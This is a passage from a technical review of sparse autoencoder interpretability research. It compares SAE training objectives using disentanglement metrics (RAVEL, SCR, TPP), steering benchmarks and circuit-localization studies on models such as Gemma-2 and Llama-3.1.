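Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each profession. Let $D_{ij}$ be the accuracy that the classifier for profession $j$ loses when the test zeroes the latents most relevant to profession $i$. The score is

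$$\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,D_{ii}-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,D_{ij},$$

which is high if zeroing the dentist latents harms only the dentist classifier.

Karvonen and colleagues added SCR and TPP because RAVEL can be too lenient. Swapping a few strong latents may change the model's answer even if many other latents carry the same attribute, whereas zeroing latents removes a concept only if they contain all of it. But the classifiers in SCR and TPP read the SAE's output directly, without running the rest of the language model, so latents could do well on both tests even if the model doesn't use them. RAVEL and unlearning are therefore more relevant to causal faithfulness, though unlearning relies on a single set of questions because Gemma-2-2B did poorly on most of the alternatives.

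### Cross-entropy and disentanglement

A smaller cross-entropy gap doesn't reliably predict better disentanglement. With fewer than 100 latents active, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven types on the loss-recovered score, yet Karvonen and colleagues found that the largest Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL, SCR and TPP. ReLU SAEs came last on loss recovered and did worse than the other types on all three disentanglement metrics.

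SAE types differ in several ways at once. Karvonen's KL fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison because it trains finished SAEBench SAEs for another 15 million tokens on squared error plus KL. The cross-entropy gap fell for both ReLU and top-k SAEs. For ReLU SAEs, RAVEL scores improved substantially while SCR and TPP got worse. For top-k SAEs, the changes were smaller, less consistent and mostly in the opposite direction, with SCR and TPP improving while RAVEL and unlearning got worse.

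Even the RAVEL gain for ReLU SAEs may come from better reconstruction rather than from latents that separate attributes better. SAEBench doesn't add the reconstruction error back on RAVEL, so the model has to answer from the SAE's imperfect output, and ReLU SAEs have the worst reconstructions. Rescoring the same SAEs with the error added back would help distinguish these explanations.

SAEs trained end to end from the start did worse on RAVEL, SCR, TPP and absorption than SAEs trained on squared error, despite similar cross-entropy losses. Karvonen suspects correlated training data is the cause, because a KL loss requires whole texts in order, so activations can't be shuffled. However, raising the batch size from 2 to 32 texts during fine-tuning made no significant difference.

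Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end SAEs may be more faithful to a model whose own representations are entangled, and that the benchmarks reward disentanglement. This is a reasonable concern about some of the metrics, but a weak defence of the SAEs' results on RAVEL. DAS reaches 0.87 there, so the model does hold these attributes in largely separable directions, and a dictionary that mixes them fails to capture that separation.

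### What remains of the Matryoshka advantage

Matryoshka training makes the first latents in the dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own. Karvonen and colleagues report that it gives the best results on five of the eight metrics: RAVEL, SCR, TPP, absorption and sparse probing, which measures how well a single latent predicts a labelled concept. The advantage applies to dictionaries of 65,000 latents with an L0 of up to about 200. In an online update, they describe Matryoshka SAEs as only near best on sparse probing and warn that the advantage may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs do not lead on SCR.

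Two of the five metrics have since turned out to be unreliable. In May 2026, Chanin, a SAEBench co-author, published an audit using 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations with known features. With 10 latents zeroed, TPP scores had a rank correlation of −0.03 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. The correlation rose to +0.42 when Chanin built the test from features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, even though a valid metric should show no correlation for such features.

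SCR tracked SAE quality better with 10 latents zeroed (a correlation of +0.65), but with 500 the correlation fell to −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. Even with 10, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored a perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR with 10 latents also declined during training for two of four SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

Without SCR and TPP, the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. The nested loss is designed specifically to reduce absorption, and sparse probing involves no intervention. Of the five metrics, that leaves only RAVEL as evidence that Matryoshka latents give better control over the model.

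RAVEL's disentangle score was repeatable in the audit. When Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.001, so two single scores need to differ by about 0.004 to be reliably different. The Cause half of the score was much noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.019 and a threshold of 0.075. Since the average of Cause and Iso is so stable, the two must move in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts. The mask evidently settles on a different trade-off each time between changing the target and preserving everything else, so comparisons should use the average. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against known features, because it needs a real language model to intervene on, so the audit doesn't establish that the score measures the right thing.

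### RAVEL scores at unequal sparsity

In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reported RAVEL scores for BatchTopK SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and a new method called BeFOND at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the table gives the best score, with its target L0 in brackets.

| Dictionary size | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | BeFOND |
|---|---|---|---|
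| 16,000 | 0.729 (400) | 0.731 (400) | 0.786 |
| 65,000 | 0.745 (800) | 0.737 (400) | 0.814 |
| 131,000 | 0.751 (600) | 0.739 (400) | 0.816 |
| 524,000 | 0.748 (800) | 0.743 (400) | 0.827 |

At the three larger sizes, BatchTopK leads Matryoshka by more than 0.004, but that threshold covers only the variation from scoring the same SAE repeatedly. Retraining the SAE with another seed adds variation, with a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.005 in these results. With a standard deviation of 0.005, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 0.02 for comparing two single SAEs, which is nearly the whole range of scores in the BatchTopK and Matryoshka columns. The paper averages over five seeds, which lowers the threshold considerably, and BatchTopK's lead at 131,000 latents is then larger than chance would explain.

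The remaining problem is that BatchTopK's best SAEs have more active latents. At the same target L0 of 400, the two types score almost the same, with 0.729 and 0.731 at the smallest size and 0.740 and 0.737 at 65,000 latents.

Sparsity matters far more than the choice between these two types. Published Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents score 0.599 at an L0 of 22, 0.696 at 82 and 0.749 at 445. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when few latents can be active, each has to combine several concepts, as a single Paris latent would. A higher L0 also makes more active latents available to the mask, which could raise the score even if no single latent were cleaner. Either way, anyone comparing SAEs at unequal L0 can easily mistake an effect of sparsity for an effect of the training objective.

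These ties suggest that the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on RAVEL is limited to sparse dictionaries. They don't refute the SAEBench result, which covers lower values of L0 and SAEs trained on ten times as many tokens.

BeFOND's lead is much too large to be noise. It has no encoder. For each input, it repeatedly updates the probability that each latent is on, and latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. Its learning rule also compensates for the slow learning of rarely active latents. Leaving out some terms, the loss is

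$$\text{reconstruction error}+\beta\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(r_i,\pi_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the probability that latent $i$ is on for this input and $\pi_i$ is the latent's learned prior probability of being on. For a latent that is definitely on, the KL term is $-\log \pi_i$, the length of the code for that fact. BeFOND therefore in effect trains partly on description length, which makes it the closest thing to a language-model test of that objective.

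BeFOND's gain seems more likely to come from how it infers and learns its latents than from its loss. A baseline that also minimises a free energy, the quantity behind this loss, but learns its dictionary with a standard optimiser scored only 0.685 to 0.734. BeFOND achieves its gain without any loss term for the model's output, but it takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

### RAVEL, SCR and TPP by objective

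The table below compares each objective with ordinary local training. A dash marks a result that the SAEBench, KL fine-tuning and BeFOND papers do not report.

| Objective | Best RAVEL score | RAVEL against local SAEs | SCR and TPP against local SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local (BatchTopK) | 0.751 | baseline | baseline |
| KL fine-tuning, ReLU | chart only | higher | lower |
| KL fine-tuning, top-k | chart only | lower | higher |
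| End-to-end from the start | chart only | lower | lower |
| Matryoshka | 0.743 | higher at an L0 of 40 to 200, tied at 400 | higher |
| Free energy (BeFOND) | 0.827 | higher | – |
| Transcoder | – | – | – |
| Gradient SAE | – | – | – |
| SAE selected by description length | – | – | – |
| DAS with a mask (supervised) | 0.87 | higher | – |

RAVEL scores from SAEBench can't be compared directly with those from MIB, the benchmark with the broadest comparison between SAEs and DAS, because the tests are too different and their scores are not on the same scale. Gemma Scope SAEs score around 0.70 on SAEBench at ordinary sparsity, but the same family averages about 55% across continent, country and language on MIB. A score of 0.75 on SAEBench therefore doesn't show that an SAE beats DAS, which averages 57% for country on MIB.

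SAEBench uses one middle layer and includes data on Nobel laureates, while MIB tests many layers and uses only data on cities. MIB also has harder source inputs and, unlike SAEBench, adds the reconstruction error back after the swap.

Comparing methods within each benchmark is safer. On SAEBench, the best ordinary SAEs score about 12 points below DAS. On MIB, the average gap for Gemma-2 is 8 to 11 points, depending on the attribute. The two benchmarks roughly agree, although SAEBench trained DAS for ten passes over the data and the SAE masks for only two. BeFOND would be about 4 points below DAS if its scores are comparable with SAEBench's DAS score. The fraction of the gap between masked neurons and DAS that these dictionaries close is unknown, because SAEBench doesn't report a RAVEL score for masked neurons.

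### Steering against supervised baselines

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with supervised methods on steering, using two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the written labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. They trained the supervised methods on 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed it.

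The researchers tested each method by steering the model while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the score 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

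The simplest supervised method is difference-in-means. It subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and adds a multiple of the resulting vector $w$:

$$h' = h+\alpha w .$$

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, also uses a single direction per concept but learns it by gradient descent. Training adjusts the direction to make the model more likely to produce the example responses and to detect the concept. ReFT-r1 is therefore closely related to DAS, which also learns a direction from its effect on the model's output.

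Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong latents for steering. The table combines AxBench's scores for Gemma-2-9B with theirs. LoRA learns low-rank updates to the model's weights, and LoReFT learns low-rank edits to its activations.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
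| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In AxBench's own results, SAEs do worse than difference-in-means at both layers and reach about a third of ReFT-r1's score. Asking the model to include the concept works far better than any of the other methods.

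### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

The labels that AxBench relied on describe the text that activates a latent, which may have little to do with what the latent makes the model write. Arad and colleagues measure the second property with an output score. They first multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to list the 20 tokens it most promotes. Then they amplify the latent strongly while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the score is

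$$\Bigl(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Bigr)\,p ,$$

minus the same quantity without the intervention, which is usually negligible. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is close to 1 and the score is roughly the token's probability.

One latent at layer 8 of the example model activates on words like "primary" but has an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it a little has no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produces fluent sentences about hair, although the tokens that activate it most strongly are not words about hair. Latents seldom have both a high output score and a close match between the tokens that activate them and the tokens they promote. Close matches are common in early layers, while high output scores are common in late layers.

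Arad and colleagues describe the improvement over AxBench as two- to threefold, but filtering features explains only part of it. Their SAEs already did better than AxBench's before filtering. At layer 20, filtering accounts for 0.253 of the 0.355 improvement. At layer 31, it accounts for only 0.083 of 0.330, so about three-quarters of the improvement must come from other differences in their experiment, such as how they set the steering strength. Difference-in-means might benefit from the same changes.

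Filtering also drops the concepts whose latents score low, so the SAE average covers fewer concepts. The supervised methods' averages cover all 500. In a separate experiment on Gemma-2 SAEs, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. The filtered SAE score of 0.546 is not directly comparable with ReFT-r1's 0.630, because the dropped concepts may be hard for every method. Anyone who needs one of those concepts still has no good SAE latent for it.

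The basic point about selection has held up well. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that statistics about when latents are active generally can't determine what changing a latent will do. An intervention can move activations in a direction that ordinary text never does, and observation gives no information about the model's response there. Gradients do. If an intervention adds $\Delta$ to the activation $h$ and $F$ is the log-probability of the answer, the estimated effect is the average of

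$$\Delta\cdot\nabla F(h) .$$

Across four published pairs of models and SAEs, this estimate correctly predicted whether zeroing a latent would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91 to 97% of the cases where zeroing had any effect. A linear probe was right in 17 to 35% of cases, which is worse than guessing, probably because the probe uses only the last token and predicts no change for latents that are inactive there. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that a statistical test ranked first barely changed this probability, while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

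Other papers from 2026 also focus on selecting latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best for steering, and that adding related latents split off from the same concept can help. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discards latents that barely change the output distribution. The share of remaining latents that still didn't respond at any strength tried ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36, so an effect on the output seems necessary for steering but not sufficient. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench that uses Stack Exchange labels, concludes that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

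### Objective and selection as separate causes

Arad and colleagues report an improvement from changing which latents they chose and how they steered with them. They used existing Gemma Scope SAEs throughout, so the improvement is not evidence about training objectives. RAVEL is more informative about objectives because its mask already selects latents by their effect on the model's answer. If two SAEs have the same L0 and similar reconstruction error, a difference in their RAVEL scores is more likely to come from the dictionaries themselves.

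Few steering comparisons vary the training objective, and their results are mixed. Olmo and colleagues' gradient SAEs steered better than top-k SAEs, mostly because fewer of their latents had no effect. Filtering an ordinary SAE's latents by their effect on the output might achieve much the same without retraining. Lee and Heimersheim found that latents from SAEs trained only on KL divergence changed the output less than latents from locally trained SAEs when steered by the same amount, so training on the output doesn't necessarily produce latents that control it.

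A fair test would apply the same output filter to SAEs that differ only in their objective, and report how many concepts remain as well as how well the remaining latents steer. Suppose 40% of a local SAE's latents pass the filter, and 70% pass with another objective. The average steering score of the latents that pass might not change, but the new SAE could steer towards nearly twice as many concepts.

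## Evidence from circuit localization

RAVEL and steering usually test a dictionary at one place in the model. A circuit, the set of components and connections that a model uses for a task, covers many places. If a dictionary's latents are the units the model computes with, a few latents across the layers should be enough to perform the task, and it should take more neurons than latents to do so.

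### Two ways to score a circuit

In MIB, the nodes of a circuit are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge is the route by which one node's output reaches another's input. To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues leave it intact and give everything outside it the values from a counterfactual input, usually one with a different right answer. Let $m$ be the logit difference between the original answer and the counterfactual one, which measures how strongly the model prefers the original. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

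$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. If the full network has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit −4 and the circuit 2, its faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

Any circuit reaches 1 if it includes everything, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $C_k$ contains a share $k$ of the edges, their two metrics are

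$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk .$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Here are two invented methods, with straight lines between the measured sizes:

| Method | No edges | 20% | 60% | All edges | CPR | CMD |
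|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

With 60% of the edges, method B's circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because it leaves out components that reduce support for that answer. This raises CPR but makes CMD worse. CMD is the better measure of causal faithfulness, since an account of how a model works should include the parts that hurt its performance.

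### What MIB's circuit track leaves out

Measuring the effect of every edge exactly takes one run of the model per edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the gradient by the change in each activation, much as Guo and colleagues did for latents. A more accurate version, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. The table gives CMD for some of Mueller and colleagues' methods.

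| What the method scores | Name tracking, GPT-2 | Name tracking, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | Science (easy), Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edges, exact effects | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Edges, one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Edges, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
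| Nodes, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Integrated gradients on edges work best overall. Node-level circuits do worse partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. Exact effects do surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples there, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

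Arad and colleagues report that teams in the 2025 shared task averaged the scores of several methods, discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples, or scored whole paths. CMD on name tracking had little room left to improve, but one ensemble raised CPR on GPT-2 to 2.43, from 1.85 for integrated gradients. The two scores can evidently come from different circuits. On Gemma-2, integrated gradients have a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for name tracking, but a single series of circuits with that CPR would have a CMD of at least 2.20. Presumably the CPR circuits contain the edges with the most positive effects, and the CMD circuits contain those with the largest effects of either sign.

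None of these baselines or entries uses a sparse dictionary. A circuit of heads and blocks can have a CMD near zero even if we don't know what the heads represent. DAS is also absent from this track, because it looks for one named variable at one site, while the track ranks connections across the whole model. The fraction of the gap closed therefore has no direct counterpart here. The nearest substitute is to select equal numbers of latents and neurons by the same method and compare their faithfulness.

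Studies of dictionary circuits measure size by counting nodes. MIB's measure of size would not work for these circuits. It counts one coordinate of a component's $d$-dimensional output as $1/d$ of the component's edges. If it likewise counted one latent in a dictionary of $D$ latents as $1/D$, doubling the dictionary would halve the measured size of a circuit with the same number of latents.

### Sparse feature circuits

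Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from the latents of SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They trained a separate SAE on the output of every attention block and MLP, and on the residual stream at every layer. Each activation is then exactly

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,d_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. They treated each latent as a node and each $\varepsilon$ as one more, the error node. The model runs normally until someone changes a node.

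The task was subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Nodes were selected by integrated gradients, and all the others were set to their average values. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half.

This comparison favors the SAEs, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because an error node counts as one node but contains an entire vector. The errors make up 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations, but we can't infer from this how much of the effect they carry. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. Removing only the errors of the attention blocks and MLPs did less harm. So in this model, the residual-stream latents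 are not sufficient by themselves.

The latents do better in the reverse test, in which Marks and colleagues removed the circuit and kept everything else, including the errors. Removing only a few latents eliminated the model's performance on the task, whereas getting the same result with neurons required removing hundreds. The errors therefore can't perform the task without those latents.

They also noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in better SAEs, and suggest using this share to measure an SAE's quality. Using it to compare training objectives would be unfair to end-to-end SAEs. At layer 6, the reconstructions from Braun and colleagues' KL-only SAE are only 31% as long as the original activations, so most of the activation would end up in the error node, even though the model predicts well without that node. Removing the error nodes altogether would be a fairer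 test.

Circuits small enough to read explain much less of the model's behavior. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left, and the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21. The circuit still suggests a plausible mechanism, in which some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect where the relative clause begins and help carry the subject's number to the end of it.

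The latents were also useful for editing. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, a set-up that SAEBench later adapted for its test of spurious correlations. They inspected the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy at telling professors from nurses rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Removing 55 neurons instead gave 75.5%, even though they chose those neurons using labels from the balanced data.

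### A better choice of neurons

The neurons in these comparisons are coordinates of a block's output or of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argue that this is the wrong baseline. An MLP's nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, so hidden neurons, unlike output coordinates, are natural units of the computation. On the same agreement task in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

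With integrated gradients, SAE latents still had a modest lead over hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which holds the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of the MLP's nonlinearity at their values for the current input. This makes the rest of the computation easier to attribute with a single backward pass. They used the simplified model only to rank nodes, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model. With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the behaviour. This matched SAEs on the MLP outputs, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes. Results on two Gemma-2 models were in the same direction.

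For this task, SAEs trained for reconstruction therefore have no clear advantage in circuit size over the neurons of the MLPs they describe. Most of the large advantage SAEs had in Marks and colleagues' experiment may have come from the choice of baseline, though the two studies also used very different models. Using hidden neurons also avoids reconstruction error. The attention blocks still work in a circuit restricted to MLP neurons, so the result doesn't mean that 200 neurons perform the whole task.

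Circuits of equal size are not necessarily equally readable. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily. They traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, found 257 important neurons, and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into groups for Texas, Dallas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin", much like the groups earlier work found in another model using cross-layer transcoders. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. Only the intervention on the states group left the top answer unchanged.

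DAS could supply the missing upper reference on the agreement task. At each layer it could learn a subspace for the subject's number, and the circuit would keep only those subspaces. Researchers could then compare local SAEs, end-to-end SAEs, transcoders and hidden neurons on the same sentences at equal size, with and without error nodes. The comparison would again have both an upper and a lower reference, but only for a task whose variables researchers can name in advance.

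### The "greater-than" task

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with hidden neurons on a task that earlier researchers had analysed. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 37. The transcoder circuit was consistent with the earlier finding that the MLP in layer 10 matters a great deal for this task. The circuit also linked the important latents back, through one attention head in layer 9, to latents for two-digit numbers in the first layer. The three layer 10 latents that varied most each respond to years in a certain range and promote the years that follow.

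To compare transcoder latents with MLP neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues ran the model on 100 such prompts, ranked latents and neurons by how much their activations varied, and set all but the top $k$ to zero. The transcoder did better than the neurons with fewer than 24 units. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced its performance, because that latent promotes all two-digit years about equally. Without it, a handful of latents recovered most of the original performance, while many more neurons were needed to do the same. The full transcoder still performed worse than the original MLP.

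The procedure probably favours the transcoder. Most latents are inactive on any given prompt, so setting them to zero changes nothing. Hidden neurons in GPT-2 are seldom exactly zero, and zeroing thousands of them also removes what they contribute regardless of the year in the prompt. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues avoid this by using average values instead of zeros. Variance is also a crude way to choose units, as the 24th latent shows. Repeating the test with RelP and average values would show how much of the transcoder's lead remains.

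Dunefsky and colleagues also tested whether they could use circuits to work out what a latent does before reading the text that activates it. They traced the connections of one latent in layer 8 back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and activating texts such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" confirmed this. This is good evidence that the connections are informative, though Dunefsky and colleagues describe it as one of a few qualitative case studies.

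### Attribution graphs

Cross-layer transcoders extend this approach to a whole model. Ameisen and colleagues represent the computation on one prompt as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs. The weight of an edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $z_s$ is the activation value of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct linear routes between them. This is the transcoder factorisation with attention included, and for a given prompt the weights into a latent add up to its value before the activation threshold. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and costs 20% of the explained behaviour. What remains often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar latents by hand.

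With every MLP replaced, the 18-layer research model kept its most likely next token on only half of the test prompts, and errors can build up from layer to layer. The replacement still does better than keeping only the most active neurons, but Arora and colleagues point out that this baseline is weak because it chooses neurons by activation, and that a proper control would run the same gradient-based tracing on neurons.

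The graphs come from the version with the errors added back. Adding the errors guarantees that this version exactly matches the original model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence about the mechanism. The evidence comes from interventions on the original model, in which Ameisen and colleagues set a group of latents to the negative of their normal values and checked whether the groups that depend on it in the graph weakened.

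Their clearest example is 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, one path computes the answer's last digit, 5, and others estimate its size. Together they give 95. Suppressing the latents for numbers ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

In this account the model doesn't need a carry, because the approximate sum and the last digit already determine the answer. If Llama-3.1 adds in a similar way, this would explain why DAS found no convincing carry variable in it, but the two models could differ. Even so, researchers can use a graph of unsupervised latents to find candidate variables to test with DAS, and no score relative to DAS measures this use of a dictionary.

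These interventions are more lenient than interchange interventions. They can set latents to negative values, which never occur in normal operation. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed and chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the output. They describe the results as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. In their stricter test of mechanistic faithfulness, agreement was only moderate after one layer and got worse over later layers.

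### Computation hidden in errors and attention

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Suppose a latent has a value of 2.0 before thresholding, with 1.2 coming from earlier latents and 0.8 from an error node. We can use the graph to trace the 1.2 back to the prompt, but we can trace the other 0.8, or 40%, only as far as the error node. That part might come from the same words as the rest, or from a separate mechanism that the transcoder missed.

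The graph also doesn't show why attention heads attend to particular tokens, though it includes the information they move between tokens. When the 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by directing attention.

The choice of dictionary can also change the explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. When they do, at least one circuit must be misleading, and matching the model's output isn't enough to tell which.

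### Transcoder circuits in current research

Transcoder circuits are now in fairly wide use. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have jointly replicated and extended the attribution-graph work and published the results on Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used such circuits to study whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". The largest model traced, with 14 billion parameters, has latents for "accountant" that are active before it writes the article. Setting these planning latents to zero made "an" less likely. On prompts that a model got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while doing the same to random latents did not help. The effect was close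 to zero when the right article was "a", which is more common.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, traced how Qwen-3 models write, update and read stored memories. They set the ten most recurrent latents of each circuit to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing random active latents from the same layers. In the smallest model, removing the circuit that decides whether to add, update or delete a memory changed the probability of the model's answer by 0.259 more than removing random latents did. For the circuit that writes memories, the difference was 0.004, indistinguishable from zero. The difference for writing rose to 0.697 in the 4-billion-parameter model and fell to 0.224 in the 8-billion one. But removing 100 latents instead of ten raised the 8-billion model's figure to 0.358, so some of the apparent decline came from the circuit being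 spread over more latents. Comparing dictionaries by removing a single fixed number of latents could mislead in the same way.

Random latents are a weak baseline. Beating them shows that the chosen latents matter more than others in the same transcoder, but not whether neurons or SAE latents would have worked better. These studies are evidence that researchers can get testable findings from transcoder circuits, but not that one training objective is better than another.

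## Training on task-specific or contrastive activations

Researchers can also keep an SAE's loss the same and change the text it trains on. Because squared error rewards explaining variance, an SAE is more likely to represent a distinction that accounts for more of the variance in its training data. Changing the text is easy and works with any loss or architecture, but choosing it can bring back some of the supervision that SAEs are meant to avoid.

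### Rare distinctions and squared error

Suppose a model records which of two names came first by adding a vector of length 2 to an activation, pointing one way or the opposite way. An SAE without latents for this distinction has an extra squared error of 4 on each token where it applies. On web text that might be one token in 100,000, so adding the latents would lower the average error by only 0.00004. A latent that separates the uses of the word "by" more finely, and removes an error of 0.1 on 1% of tokens, would lower it by 0.001, which is 25 times as much. A dictionary with limited room will therefore learn the "by" latent instead of the ones for name order.

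If every training example is a sentence with two names, the name distinction is worth 4 and the finer "by" latent may be worth nothing. The sparsity penalty doesn't correct the bias on web text, because it applies to a latent only when that latent is active. A rare latent therefore adds little to the total penalty, but it also does little to reduce the total reconstruction error.

### A supervised dictionary for name tracking

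*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compared the two kinds of training data on the name-tracking task in GPT-2 small. Earlier research had traced this task to 26 attention heads, which pass along three facts about the prompt: the answer ("Mary" in the earlier example), the repeated name ("John"), and which name comes first.

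To see what a good dictionary could achieve, Makelov and colleagues built one by averaging activations over 20,000 prompts. If $a$ is a head's activation, the vector for the answer "Mary" is

$$u_{Mary} = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid \text{answer is Mary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three such vectors, one for each fact. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, one adds $u_{Mike}-u_{Mary}$. Simple averages work here because the three facts vary independently in the dataset. For attributes that depend on each other, Makelov and colleagues recommend least-squares regression instead.

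They compared each edit with an ideal one, which inserts the activation from a prompt where only the chosen fact differs. In the paper's 2024 version, the supervised edits gave the same next token as the ideal edit more than 80% of the time. The exception was the repeated name, where leaving the activation unchanged already matched the ideal edit so often that the test was uninformative.

This dictionary is a different kind of upper reference from DAS. Its vectors weren't trained on the effect of an intervention, so DAS might well do better on the same heads. Makelov and colleagues also didn't include masked neurons, so the fraction of the gap closed is unknown.

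### Task text compared with web text

Makelov and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on the task prompts and another on 250 million activations from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They compared both sets with the supervised dictionary in three ways.

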